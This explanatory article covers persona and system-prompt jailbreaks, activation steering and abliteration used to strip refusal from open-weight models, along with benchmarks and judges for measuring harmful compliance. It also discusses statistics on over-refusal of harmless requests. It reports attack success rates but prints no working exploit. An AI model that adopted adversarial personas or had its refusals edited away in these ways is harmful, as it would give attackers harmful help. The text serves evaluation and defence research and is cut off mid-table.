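# Persona and system-prompt attacks on refusal in open-weight language models

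## What makes an open-weight model refuse, and who can change that?

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. OpenAI, Alibaba and smaller firms such as DeepSeek have published such models. Most of the chat versions refuse some requests, so a user who asks for help with a bomb or a phishing campaign gets a short apology instead of an answer. Developers train this behaviour into the model before release, but they lose control of it afterwards because whoever runs the model can change its parameters or write its system prompt, the instructions that come before each conversation.

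Two families of attack use these freedoms. In the first, the attacker gives the model a character to play, usually one for whom refusing would be out of character. In the second, the attacker leaves the wording of the request unchanged and suppresses refusal by altering the model's internal computations.

### How a model learns to refuse

A developer first trains a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it doesn't consistently answer questions, let alone refuse them. It learns to do both in post-training, a later and much shorter stage in which the developer turns it into an assistant.

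Post-training commonly has two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. In preference training, people or another model compare two responses to the same request, and the training makes responses like the preferred one more likely. The preferred response is a refusal when the user asks for help building a weapon, but a helpful answer when a harmless question merely sounds alarming, such as how to kill a stuck computer process.

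A model's tendency to refuse is spread over the same billions of parameters that store its knowledge of grammar and chemistry. The model contains no list of banned subjects that a developer could lock, and the tendency errs in both directions. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News/NPR, May 2026) reports that some harmful requests succeed when users pose them as poems, while other users complain of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Over-refusal also matters commercially. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused benign questions about cybersecurity and biology, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (2026).

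### The chat template and the system prompt

A language model takes in a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, which software builds from the separate messages using a fixed pattern called a chat template. The template marks where each message begins and ends and labels it as coming from the system, the user or the assistant. After the user's latest message, it adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues the text from there. Developers normally publish the template with the weights because post-training used the same pattern and the model works best with it.

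The system prompt is text, placed before a conversation, that sets the model's role and rules. An airline might use it to confine a model to questions about bookings, and a language school might use it to have the model play a Parisian waiter. It usually fills the first slot in the template. A few models have no such slot, including Google's early Gemma models, and people who ran those put the instructions at the top of the user's first message.

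Developers train models to follow instructions in the system prompt, including instructions to play a character. Many also train the model to rank the system prompt above the user's messages, so that a customer cannot talk an airline's assistant out of its rules. This training also helps an attacker who can write the system prompt. Developers cannot simply teach the model to ignore assigned characters, because most of them are legitimate.

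### Activations and the residual stream

A model's weights are its parameters, which are fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the model calculates from those weights and the text so far, and they change with every token.

Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In the smallest Llama 3 model, from Meta, the vector has 4,096 entries and the stack has 32 layers. Each layer takes the current vector *h*, computes *f(h)* from it and passes on the sum, *h + f(h)*. This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a probability for each possible next token.

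Layers add to the vector rather than replacing it, so information that an early layer writes can remain available to all the later ones. Someone with access to the stream can also add to the vector or subtract from it between two layers, and the remaining layers will then work from the altered vector. Labonne (2024), in *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, popularised a finding by Arditi and colleagues that a specific direction in the residual stream mediates refusal, which makes refusal a possible target for such edits.

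### Who can change what

Whether someone can mount a given attack depends on which of these parts they can reach.

| Party | Can change | Cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| User of a hosted chat service | Their own messages | System prompt, the host's filters and logs, activations, weights |
| Operator who writes the system prompt | The model's role and rules, as well as the messages sent to it | The host's filters and logs, activations, weights |
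| Person who holds the weights | All text, the chat template, the opening words of the response, activations, weights | Nothing in the model itself; hardware and skill set the limits |

The operator in the middle row is typically a company that builds a product on another firm's model. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home has all three roles in the table.

A persona is a character or set of traits that someone tells or steers the model to adopt. A prompted persona is only text, so it needs only the operator's access. The model receives the description through the ordinary template and infers how such a character would respond. An ordinary user can try the same thing in a message, but training usually gives user messages less authority than the system prompt, which may also contradict the persona. Prompted personas therefore threaten closed models as well as open ones.

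An adversarial persona is a persona chosen to make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. It may be a few lines about temperament that mention nothing harmful. A role-play wrapper is a prompt that surrounds a request with a persona, a scenario and response instructions. An experimenter who tests only the complete wrapper cannot tell how much of the effect came from the persona.

Text prompts cannot directly edit a model's residual stream. Customers of a hosted service can only send and receive text, so they cannot add a vector between two layers. To do that, they would need the model's weights and the program that runs it. Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour. It leaves the stored weights unchanged, so the effect ends when the person running the model stops adding the vector. Abliteration is a lasting edit to a model's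 weights that suppresses refusal. Its first form removed the direction that Arditi and colleagues found. Anyone who downloads the edited copy gets a model that seldom refuses, without having to repeat the work.

Attacks tested on one recent model required different levels of access. Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, released the open-weight GLM-5.3 in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reported that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. A deceptive prompt that gave the model a role to play succeeded in 64% of tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. The rate was 92% when testers wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning, which requires control over the assistant's turn,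 and 100% for an abliterated copy. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* warns that the three rates come from different conditions, so the differences between them do not measure the effect of each further level of access. Anthropic, which sells a closed competitor, also reported that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Wright (2026) reports in *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China* that the original GLM-5.3 scored about 90% for refusal on three public sets of harmful requests, while the abliterated copy scored 3%, 2% and 12%. Anthropic found no significant loss of capability in the abliterated copy. That combination makes the edit useful to attackers. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, defines the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with intact safeguards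 and the same model without them.

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai said it had added systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring typically run as separate software around a model, so a person who downloads the weights can leave them out. The effects of the refusal training are stored in the weights, but that person can edit those too. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the preceding model, GLM-5.2, for resistance to hostile prompts, it added that users who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards however well it resists such prompts.

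The developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it after release, and can see who is using it and for what. Hadley (2026), director of Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, makes this point in *Guardrails Under Test*. A developer can't do any of this with a copy of an open-weight model on someone else's computer.

### How common edited models have become

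Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing open-weight models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to an NPR report carried by WXXI News. The report also cites research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that abliterated models on the site now outnumber those with guardrails removed by other methods.

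Listings are a rough measure because uploaders often post several compressed versions of one model as separate entries, and Hugging Face's whole catalogue also grew over those two years. Downloads would be a better measure of demand, and *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) puts them in the millions for altered models. Orr co-founded Alice, which sells AI security services. Download counts also don't show how people use the models, which is hard to track because they run on private machines without an internet connection. The evidence of use is anecdotal. For example, some X users say they make pornography with abliterated models, and a participant in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI.

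Part of the growth happened because the work became easier. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that removing guardrails used to take a senior data scientist and can now be done on a laptop costing about $400. Free software automates the procedure and can finish within minutes. These figures apply to small models. For the strongest open-weight models, the obstacle is now hardware rather than expertise. ITmedia reports that Anthropic's abliteration of GLM-5.3 took about 2,200 hours of processor time on specialised chips and cost about $4,400. Tom's Hardware adds that running the edited model at a workable speed takes an enormous amount of computing power.

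### The dispute over hosting

A commercial host also removes the hardware obstacle. Abliteration, a Palo Alto company founded in 2025 and named after the technique, rents out access to edited models. On 31 August 2026 it launched a version of GLM-5.3 that the company says does the offensive security and testing work other models refuse, Gizmodo reported two days later. The company's product page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, shows a console with a field for the customer's system prompt. Customers therefore have operator-level access to a model whose weights someone else has already edited, and get the effect of the edit without holding the weights.

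The makers say that security teams need to reproduce what attackers do, and that a model that refuses to write an exploit is of little use for testing whether a system withstands one. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, quotes a co-founder, Devon, as wanting defenders to "move as fast as possible". Some security firms told TechCrunch that they find such tools valuable for advanced testing, though others prefer to fine-tune existing models. The service is more restricted than its advertising suggests. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the models will not produce text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm, and customers can set their own policies for which requests the service refuses or rewrites.

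Critics doubt that defenders will be the only customers. Wright (2026) reports in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* that TechCrunch found the service complied with requests for code to steal saved browser passwords and for help cultivating a dangerous pathogen. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them for harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to American companies selling access to dangerous capabilities without regulation.

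The defensive need is real, but it would justify a service for verified defenders, and SC Media reports that the company had not yet put robust identity checks in place. The company also advertises that it retains no customer data by default. Such a host gives up much of the advantage Hadley sees in a closed model, the ability to see who is using it and for what.

The dispute over one company reflects an older disagreement about who should decide what a model may answer. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, one of the free programs that automate abliteration, told NPR that a very small set of companies now makes that decision for everyone, and that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would "lock in power structure forever". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a milder case for open weights in a July 2026 letter endorsed by Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face, arguing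 that a broad community of researchers who can inspect a model is better placed to make its safeguards work. His argument supports publishing weights but gives no particular support to selling access to a copy with its safeguards removed.

On 23 October 2026 the company also launched a cheaper model, built on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and offered it to defenders who need "the most cyber-capable models". In Anthropic's September tests of exploit writing, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had scored 0% on measures where GLM-5.3 came close to Anthropic's Mythos, so the cheaper product may have less offensive skill than either its makers or its critics suppose.

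## How is harmful compliance measured?

Harmful compliance means giving the harmful help requested. To measure it, researchers need a fixed set of requests and a judge, which is the person, keyword list or model that labels the responses. A refusal rate alone isn't enough. The abliterated copy of GLM-5.3 refused only 3% of the harmful requests in one public set, but a response that doesn't refuse may be a vague lecture, a wrong answer or one word repeated to the end of the page rather than working instructions.

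Studies usually report harmful compliance as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the judge counts the response as a success for the attacker. An ASR depends on the requests, the judge and the test settings as well as on the model. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine evaluation set-ups in earlier work on automated attacks, with so little overlap that nobody could rank the attacks. They built a common set-up that later studies often use in whole or in part.

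### HarmBench step by step

The benchmark consists of 510 harmful "behaviours", each a short description of something that a public chat model should not do. The team used GPT-4 to summarize the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then wrote the behaviours by hand with that summary as a guide. They dropped or reworded candidates that many people would have good reasons to ask for. For example, encryption code is useful to ransomware writers, but also to developers of security software.

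Each behaviour has a subject and a form. The seven subjects are cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities and general harm. The four forms are "standard" requests that stand alone (200 behaviours), requests for copyrighted text (100), "contextual" requests that refer to a supplied passage of background material (100), and requests that come with an image (110).

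Studies of text-only models that use HarmBench leave out its images and often much of the rest. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared ways of removing refusal from ten open-weight models, using 159 standard behaviours from HarmBench and prompts from other sets. Two studies that name HarmBench may therefore share only some of their requests.

The contextual behaviours are meant to address a common objection, that a model does little harm by repeating what a search engine would show anyway. One member of the HarmBench team spent ten minutes searching Google for answers to 20 randomly chosen behaviours from each of three sets. The searcher found answers to 50% of the behaviours from AdvBench, an older benchmark, 55% of those from MaliciousInstruct, and none of the contextual ones. This is a rough check, with one searcher and 20 behaviours per set, but the gap is wide.

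Mazeika and colleagues split the behaviours into 100 for validation and 410 for testing. Developers may adjust an attack or defence on the validation set but must not tune it on the test behaviours or rewordings of them. Without this rule, a developer could tune an attack to the test behaviours and report a success rate that it would not reach on new ones.

To run a test, the experimenter applies an attack to each behaviour and obtains one or more test cases, the prompts that the model will receive. Sending the plain request serves as a baseline. The model responds to each test case with up to 512 tokens under greedy decoding, which means that it always continues with the most probable next token, so the same prompt should give the same response each time. A classifier then labels every response 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. For one behaviour, the ASR is the average of those labels:

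ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) × Σ c(f_T(x_i), y)

Here *y* is the behaviour, *g* is the attack, *f* is the model and *c* is the classifier. The attack produces *N* test cases, *x_1* to *x_N*, and *f_T(x_i)* is the model's response to *x_i*, at most *T* tokens long. If an attack produces five prompts for a behaviour and two of them work, the ASR for that behaviour is 40%. The headline figure for one attack on one model is the average ASR over all the behaviours.

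The classifier takes the behaviour as an input because a harmful response can be unrelated to that behaviour. For most behaviours, the classifier is a version of Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model that the team fine-tuned for the task. For copyright, a program instead checks whether the response contains the protected text. Many earlier classifiers failed when the team tested them on responses that begin with a refusal and then comply, on random harmless paragraphs, and on harmful answers to a different request.

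HarmBench counts an attempt at the requested behaviour as a success. For example, a response that clearly tries to write a malicious script succeeds even when the code is wrong. This separates a model's willingness from its ability, since a weak model would otherwise look safe merely because it makes mistakes. The copyright behaviours use a stricter rule, and on these the largest models had higher attack success rates than smaller ones, probably because the smaller models could not reproduce the text. On the other behaviours, size made no difference within a model family. A HarmBench score therefore measures willingness, and judging how dangerous a model is requires a separate test of what it can do.

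### What the other benchmarks add

AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, is a list of short, direct harmful requests, and HarmBench's standard behaviours follow its pattern. Researchers also use ready-made sets of prompts from the AdvBench paper to locate refusal inside a model, and Young used one such set to make his edits. Of his 972 harmful test prompts, 44 matched prompts in that set exactly or nearly, including 26 from StrongREJECT and 17 from JailbreakBench. Testing an edit on the requests used to make it gives it an unfair advantage, so he reported results with and without those 44 prompts.

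*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs 100 harmful requests, in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies, with harmless requests on the same topics. Of the harmful requests, 55 are original, 18 come from AdvBench, and 27 come from HarmBench or a related competition. For example, one harmful request asks for a business plan for a fake charity, and its harmless counterpart asks which businesses have illegally misused donations. A model that refuses both is probably reacting to the topic. The benchmark also stores the prompts and responses behind each result, so other researchers can rescore them with a different judge.

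StrongREJECT, by Souly and colleagues (2024), has 313 harmful prompts and a more detailed grading criterion than the usual yes or no. Souly and colleagues were concerned with "empty" jailbreaks, which stop a model from refusing but produce nothing useful. Later studies often use the prompts without the grading. Young scored the responses with other judges, as did In, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*. A result "on StrongREJECT" may therefore be based on a looser definition of success than the benchmark's own.

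XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, mainly measures over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words or phrasing and 200 unsafe prompts of similar structure. A model that has learned to avoid certain words will refuse many of the safe prompts.

### How far judges agree with people

The judge that needs the least compute searches each response for a few dozen refusal phrases, such as "I cannot", and counts the attack as a success if none appears. Other judges are language models. Some are trained for the task, including the HarmBench classifier and WildGuard, which labels separately whether a response refuses and whether it is harmful. Others are general chat models given a grading prompt.

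To compare judges with people, Young cites values of Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce: 0.37 for keyword matching, 0.61 for WildGuard and about 0.81 for fine-tuned language models. The formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where *p_o* is the share of responses on which two raters agree and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Suppose that a person and a judge each call half of the responses harmful. They would agree on 50% if they labelled at random. If they in fact agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.60. A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

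Kappa is hard to interpret when nearly all responses deserve the same label. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) had people mark whether responses were coherent. The raters agreed on 85.2% of them, but kappa was only 0.24 because almost every response was coherent. Those two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 81%. The same problem arises when a model refuses almost everything or almost nothing, so reports need to give the raw agreement and the share of each label alongside kappa.

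Young's three values come from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of unsafe instructions with its own human labels. The best judge, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, reached 83.8% agreement with people, and every open-source model fine-tuned for the paper passed 80%. These percentages appear to be kappas multiplied by 100, since the paper describes them as "almost perfect" on the scale normally used for kappa. During fine-tuning, the judges had seen human-labelled responses to every unsafe instruction in the benchmark. General-purpose safeguard models had not, and the paper found them unsuitable for the benchmark. The value of 0.81 therefore reflects performance on familiar instructions, and a judge may do worse on new ones.

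The ranking holds on other data, but the values are much higher. For *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), three authors labelled responses to XSTest prompts as refusals or not. Against their labels, WildGuard reached a kappa of 0.93 and keyword matching 0.80. These values are higher partly because the comparison used only responses on which the labellers agreed, which removes the hardest cases.

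Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 300 pairs of prompts and responses, 200 from jailbreaks and 100 harmless examples from XSTest. Three experts labelled the pairs and agreed about 95% of the time. Their majority vote served as the correct answer.

| Judge | Agreement with the experts | Harmless responses labelled harmful | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
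| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

Keyword rules did badly because they count a harmless answer to a harmless question as a successful attack when it contains no refusal phrase. Llama Guard, a safeguard model from Meta, missed most of the harmful responses. Llama 3 70B often refused to act as a judge when given a grading prompt from earlier work, and the 8B version often refused even with a new prompt.

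A classifier's agreement with human labels can vary from sample to sample. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested four judges on 596 responses with human labels. The HarmBench classifier agreed with the human majority on 90.1% of them, compared with 78.3% in the table. It caught 97.4% of the harmful responses (recall), and 83.5% of the responses it labelled harmful were harmful (precision). Three small chat models used as judges had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall was 0.65, 0.17 and 0.06.

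Because of these errors, the judges would give different ASRs for the same responses. The published figures imply that people found about 45% of the 596 responses harmful, while the HarmBench classifier would give an ASR of about 53%, and the three chat models about 36%, 8% and 3%. A paper that used the last of these judges could report that a badly compromised model is almost completely safe.

A judge's errors also vary with the model under test, so a ten-point gap between two models could come entirely from the judge. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several messages, Llama Guard agreed with people on 92.6% of responses from Llama 3.1 8B but 77.2% from DeepSeek-7B. Two other judges gave ASRs about 30% apart on each of DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B.

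Better grading instructions can bring a model's judgments closer to human ones. For *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), two of the authors labelled 2,000 responses to HarmBench requests without knowing which attack or model had produced them. They counted a response as a success only if it was both harmful and relevant to the request. Llama 3 70B agreed with their labels more often when given their grading prompt than when given the one from JailbreakBench. They attributed this to the list of harm categories in their prompt, since the model often failed to identify what counted as harmful.

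Human labels limit how well any judge can score. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 responses and agreed on 93.4% of them. Three large language models agreed with individual experts on 88.5% to 97.1% of responses. This suggests that on ordinary jailbreak responses, a strong model with a good grading prompt agrees with a human expert about as often as another expert does.

Harmful compliance is harder to measure in edited models. Young scored the same responses with several judges. Keyword matching and WildGuard agreed with a kappa of 0.73 on the original models, but only 0.40 on the 32 edited models in his main comparison. WildGuard and a second language-model judge, Qwen3Guard, still agreed at 0.82 across all 42 models that he edited. This suggests that keyword matching is the weaker measure but does not prove it, because two language models can make the same mistakes. Young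 had no human labels for these responses and says that neither side can be called correct. He recommends that auditors have people label a sample of the disagreements and a smaller sample of the agreements.

### From non-refusal to attack success

In Young's data, many responses that did not refuse also did not help. Of the responses from his main edited models that WildGuard did not label as refusals, the HarmBench classifier labelled 75.1% harmful. The remaining quarter did not count as attempts, even under HarmBench's generous rule.

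Suppose a researcher sends 400 harmful requests to an edited model, and it refuses 100 of them.

- The non-refusal rate is 300 out of 400, or 75%.
- If the HarmBench classifier labels 75.1% of those 300 responses harmful, about 225 count as successes, and the ASR is 56%.
- If a stricter judge labels only 56% of them harmful, 168 count as successes, and the ASR is 42%.

All three figures describe the same 400 responses. A headline could present any of them as the model's "compliance rate", though the highest is nearly twice the lowest.

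### Choices that move a score

**System prompt.** Chao and colleagues warn that results vary widely with the system prompt, sampling method and tokenization, so JailbreakBench supplies standard versions of all three. Young gave every model the same system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant." The choice matters most in research on personas, where the system prompt is itself the attack. A neutral prompt of similar length is a better baseline than no system prompt, because comparing a persona with no prompt mixes the effect of the persona with the effect of having any system prompt.

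**Sampling and number of attempts.** Greedy decoding gives one response per prompt. In ordinary use, software often samples instead, choosing each token at random according to its original or adjusted probability. A model that refuses under greedy decoding may then comply on some tries. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 10% chance per try, at least one of ten tries succeeds 65% of the time. The same model can therefore have a success rate of 10% or 65%, depending on the number of tries counted, and someone running it at home can try as often as they like. JailbreakBench's leaderboard lists the average number of queries beside each success rate for this reason.

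**Response length.** Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens generated could change an attack success rate based on keyword matching by up to 30%. In Young's main edited models, for example, keyword matching found refusal phrases in 33.8% of responses when it covered the first 100 tokens and in 42.0% when it covered up to 512. The extra phrases were mostly warnings and disclaimers late in long answers, and WildGuard labelled many of those answers as compliance. A limit can also cut an answer off before it becomes useful. About two thirds of the non-refused responses from Young's 42 edited models reached the 512-token limit, and he classed them as incomplete compliance. The test cannot show whether the missing text would have been useful.

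Some recent models write out their reasoning before answering, and researchers can often switch this off. Young did so for all the models he tested, to keep them comparable. His results therefore don't cover the reasoning mode many people use, and the reasoning may determine whether a model refuses.

**Incoherent output.** Strong edits to a model can make it repeat itself or produce nonsense. A judge that only checks for refusal keywords counts nonsense as a successful attack because it contains no refusal. Young automatically flagged empty, repetitive and unreadable responses and found that they made up at most 0.6% of any main model's output, so they barely affected his results. Fluent but wrong answers are more common and harder to detect. Young cites experiments in which Nikolić and colleagues trained models to refuse harmless topics and then jailbroke them, so that they could check the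 answers safely. Some of the jailbreaks cut accuracy by up to 92%.

The benchmarks are public, and a developer may train a model on their requests, on purpose or by accident. This can lower the model's attack success rate without making it safer, because the model may refuse the test requests but still comply with new ones on the same subjects. Young warns that this may have happened with the newer models in his comparison. Judges can also share training data with the models they score. The Allen Institute for AI built both WildGuard and the OLMo models, and the OLMo training data include about 50,000 prompts from WildGuard's training set. Young checked the OLMo results with Qwen3Guard and found similar effects.

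With 100 requests and an ASR of 50%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%. Editing a model adds more variation. When Young repeated ten edits of two small Qwen models with a different random seed, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points and a maximum of 25.2. If a study makes only one edit per model, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

### Refusing harmless requests

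A model that refused every request would have an ASR of zero but be useless, so researchers also measure over-refusal. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open-weight models, using more than 7 million responses to prompts from four benchmarks, including XSTest but not HarmBench. They sorted responses into refusals, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refused, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of toxic prompts that drew unsafe content.

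Across the 21 models the two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032, p = 0.89). Five models on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, show how widely they can diverge:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

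Airavata, an Indian model, refused two fifths of the harmless prompts and still produced unsafe content for more than a tenth of the toxic ones. Qwen refused few harmless prompts and rarely produced unsafe content for toxic ones. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence of safety, and a model can be safe without refusing much.

Twenty-one models are too few to support Al Hasan and Biswas's further claim that a model's refusal rate gives essentially no information about its vulnerability. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.46 to 0.41, so there could be a moderate relationship in either direction. The harmful compliance rates also differed substantially between their two judges, while the over-refusal rates hardly changed. They took their prompts directly from the benchmarks, so the result concerns everyday behaviour rather than behaviour under a persona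 or another attack.

Young cites earlier work on OR-Bench for the seemingly opposite finding that models which refuse more harmless prompts also refuse more harmful ones. Both findings can be true because a model can respond to a toxic prompt without refusing or saying anything unsafe, for example by arguing against it, and Al Hasan and Biswas count that response as safe. Refusals of harmless and harmful prompts may therefore rise together while the amount of unsafe content varies independently.

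When someone edits a model, its refusal of harmful requests and its refusal of harmless ones (over-refusal) tend to change together. Over-refusal fell significantly in 41 of Young's 42 edited models, and the edit to the remaining model also failed to reduce refusal of harmful requests. A study that tests only harmful requests would miss the drop in over-refusal, which many people who download such models probably want.

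### What a report must state

In and colleagues give a compact example of good reporting. They name the sources of their harmful prompts, combine the votes of judges from several model families, and give the precision (0.88) and recall (0.92) of the combined judge against human labels. They also report refusals of harmless XSTest prompts. For a reader to compare one ASR with another, a report has to state:

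- the benchmark, the number of requests used, and any categories left out;
- the exact model and version, with any edit to its weights;
- the system prompt, or the fact that there was none, and the chat template;
- the decoding method, the token limit, and whether reasoning was on;
- the number of attempts per request, and whether one success among them was enough;
- the judge, its version and grading prompt, and how much of each response it received;
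- the judge's agreement with human labels on responses from the same kind of model, as raw agreement and as kappa, with the share of each label;
- what counted as success (non-refusal, an attempt, or usable help), and how the study scored incoherent and cut-off responses;
- any overlap between the test requests and those used to build the attack or the defence;
- the same model's ASR without the attack, and its refusal rate on harmless requests;
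- a confidence interval, and for edited models the number of separate runs.

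## Does an adversarial persona make a model help, or only stop it refusing?

An adversarial persona can remove nearly all of a model's refusals without making it much more useful to an attacker. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini refused 98.7% of harmful requests without a persona and 1.3% with one, but the attack success rate (ASR) rose only from 4.8% to 5.0%. The same persona added 20 percentage points to the ASR when the experimenters also reworded the requests persuasively. Earlier researchers had obtained large amounts of harmful text using personas alone. The two results are compatible because the teams asked the models different kinds of questions and chose their personas differently.

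### Personas fitted to the request

In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) gave a model a character who would plausibly go along with a specific kind of misuse. For disinformation, the character might be a propagandist. The team listed 43 categories of content that model providers prohibited and used GPT-4 to write a test question and matching personas for each. They collected 45 responses per question from each of GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and the open-weight Vicuna-33B. Claude 2 had no system prompt, so it received the persona in the user's message.

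Without a persona, GPT-4 and Vicuna each produced harmful text in 0.23% of responses, or about 2 in 860. With a persona, the rate rose to 42.48% for GPT-4 and 35.92% for Vicuna. Claude 2 went from 1.40% to 61.03%. GPT-4 also judged which responses were harmful, and the team checked its judgments against 300 hand-labelled responses. Of the responses it called harmful, 91% were, but it missed about a third of the harmful ones. If the judge's error rates were the same for GPT-4's responses under a persona, nearly 60% of those responses were harmful.

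These figures measure how often the models produced harmful content and don't show how often they refused. The questions that Shah and colleagues include in their paper sound harmless. One asks about the roles of men and women in society. A model can answer it without saying anything harmful, but a model playing a sexist character gives a sexist answer. Averaged over the three models, the rates were especially high for xenophobia (96.30%), disinformation (82.96%) and sexism (80.74%), where the harm lies in the character's opinion or slant.

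Instructions for making a drug or a bomb require technical knowledge that a character's opinions cannot supply. Shah and colleagues obtained such instructions from GPT-4, but with a person adjusting the prompts and continuing the conversation. They estimated that this took 10 to 30 minutes, compared with one to four hours for a fully manual attack. They present these cases as examples and give no success rate.

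### One persona for every request

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, used personas unrelated to any particular request. They started from descriptions of 35 characters in novels and films, removed names and background, and ran an automated search for versions that lowered refusal rates. They then put the best persona for each target model in that model's system prompt and tested it on 520 direct requests from AdvBench and 1,200 prompts from TrustLLM, a broader benchmark. The search had used 200 other TrustLLM prompts.

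A classifier labelled each response as a refusal or not. GPT-4o-mini separately judged whether the response was unsafe, which gave the ASR, and scored its harm from 1 (none) to 5.

The AdvBench percentages for GPT-4o-mini mean that its refusals fell from 513 to 7 and its successes rose from 25 to 26. GPT-4o changed similarly, with its refusal rate falling from 99.2% to 0.8% and its attack success rate rising from 3.7% to 4.4%. Zhang and colleagues found that a model sometimes deflected a request without refusing it. The selected personas describe a manner of speaking and mention nothing harmful, so a model could stay in character and still give the user nothing useful.

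The responses did become slightly more harmful on the finer, five-point scale. The average score rose from 1.10 to 1.22 for GPT-4o-mini and from 1.10 to 1.42 for GPT-4o. Both changes are small and near the bottom of the scale, but the second suggests that the ASR missed some mildly harmful material.

The low ASRs are also close to the limit of what this method can measure. Without a persona, GPT-4o-mini gave only 7 responses that were not refusals, but the judge labelled 25 unsafe, so at least 18 were counted as both refusals and unsafe. Some responses began with a refusal and then helped, as Zhang and colleagues observed, and the judge probably also made mistakes. One additional success in 520 is therefore not evidence of a change.

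Ordinary fictional characters had much less effect than the optimised personas. The best of the original 35 reduced GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate on AdvBench to 47.5%, but GPT-4o's only to 93.7%. The characters were also less effective when Zhang and colleagues moved them from the system prompt to the end of the user's message, where the lowest refusal rate on GPT-4o-mini was 84.8%.

### Results on open-weight models

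Zhang and colleagues then tested the optimised personas on three open-weight models not used in the search. Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B were given the persona from GPT-4o-mini, and DeepSeek-V3 was given the one from GPT-4o. The table shows the AdvBench results, along with those for persuasive rewording, an existing method that makes a harmful request look innocuous.

| Model | Refusals: plain request | Refusals: with persona | ASR: plain request | ASR: with persona | ASR: rewording alone | ASR: rewording and persona |
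|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
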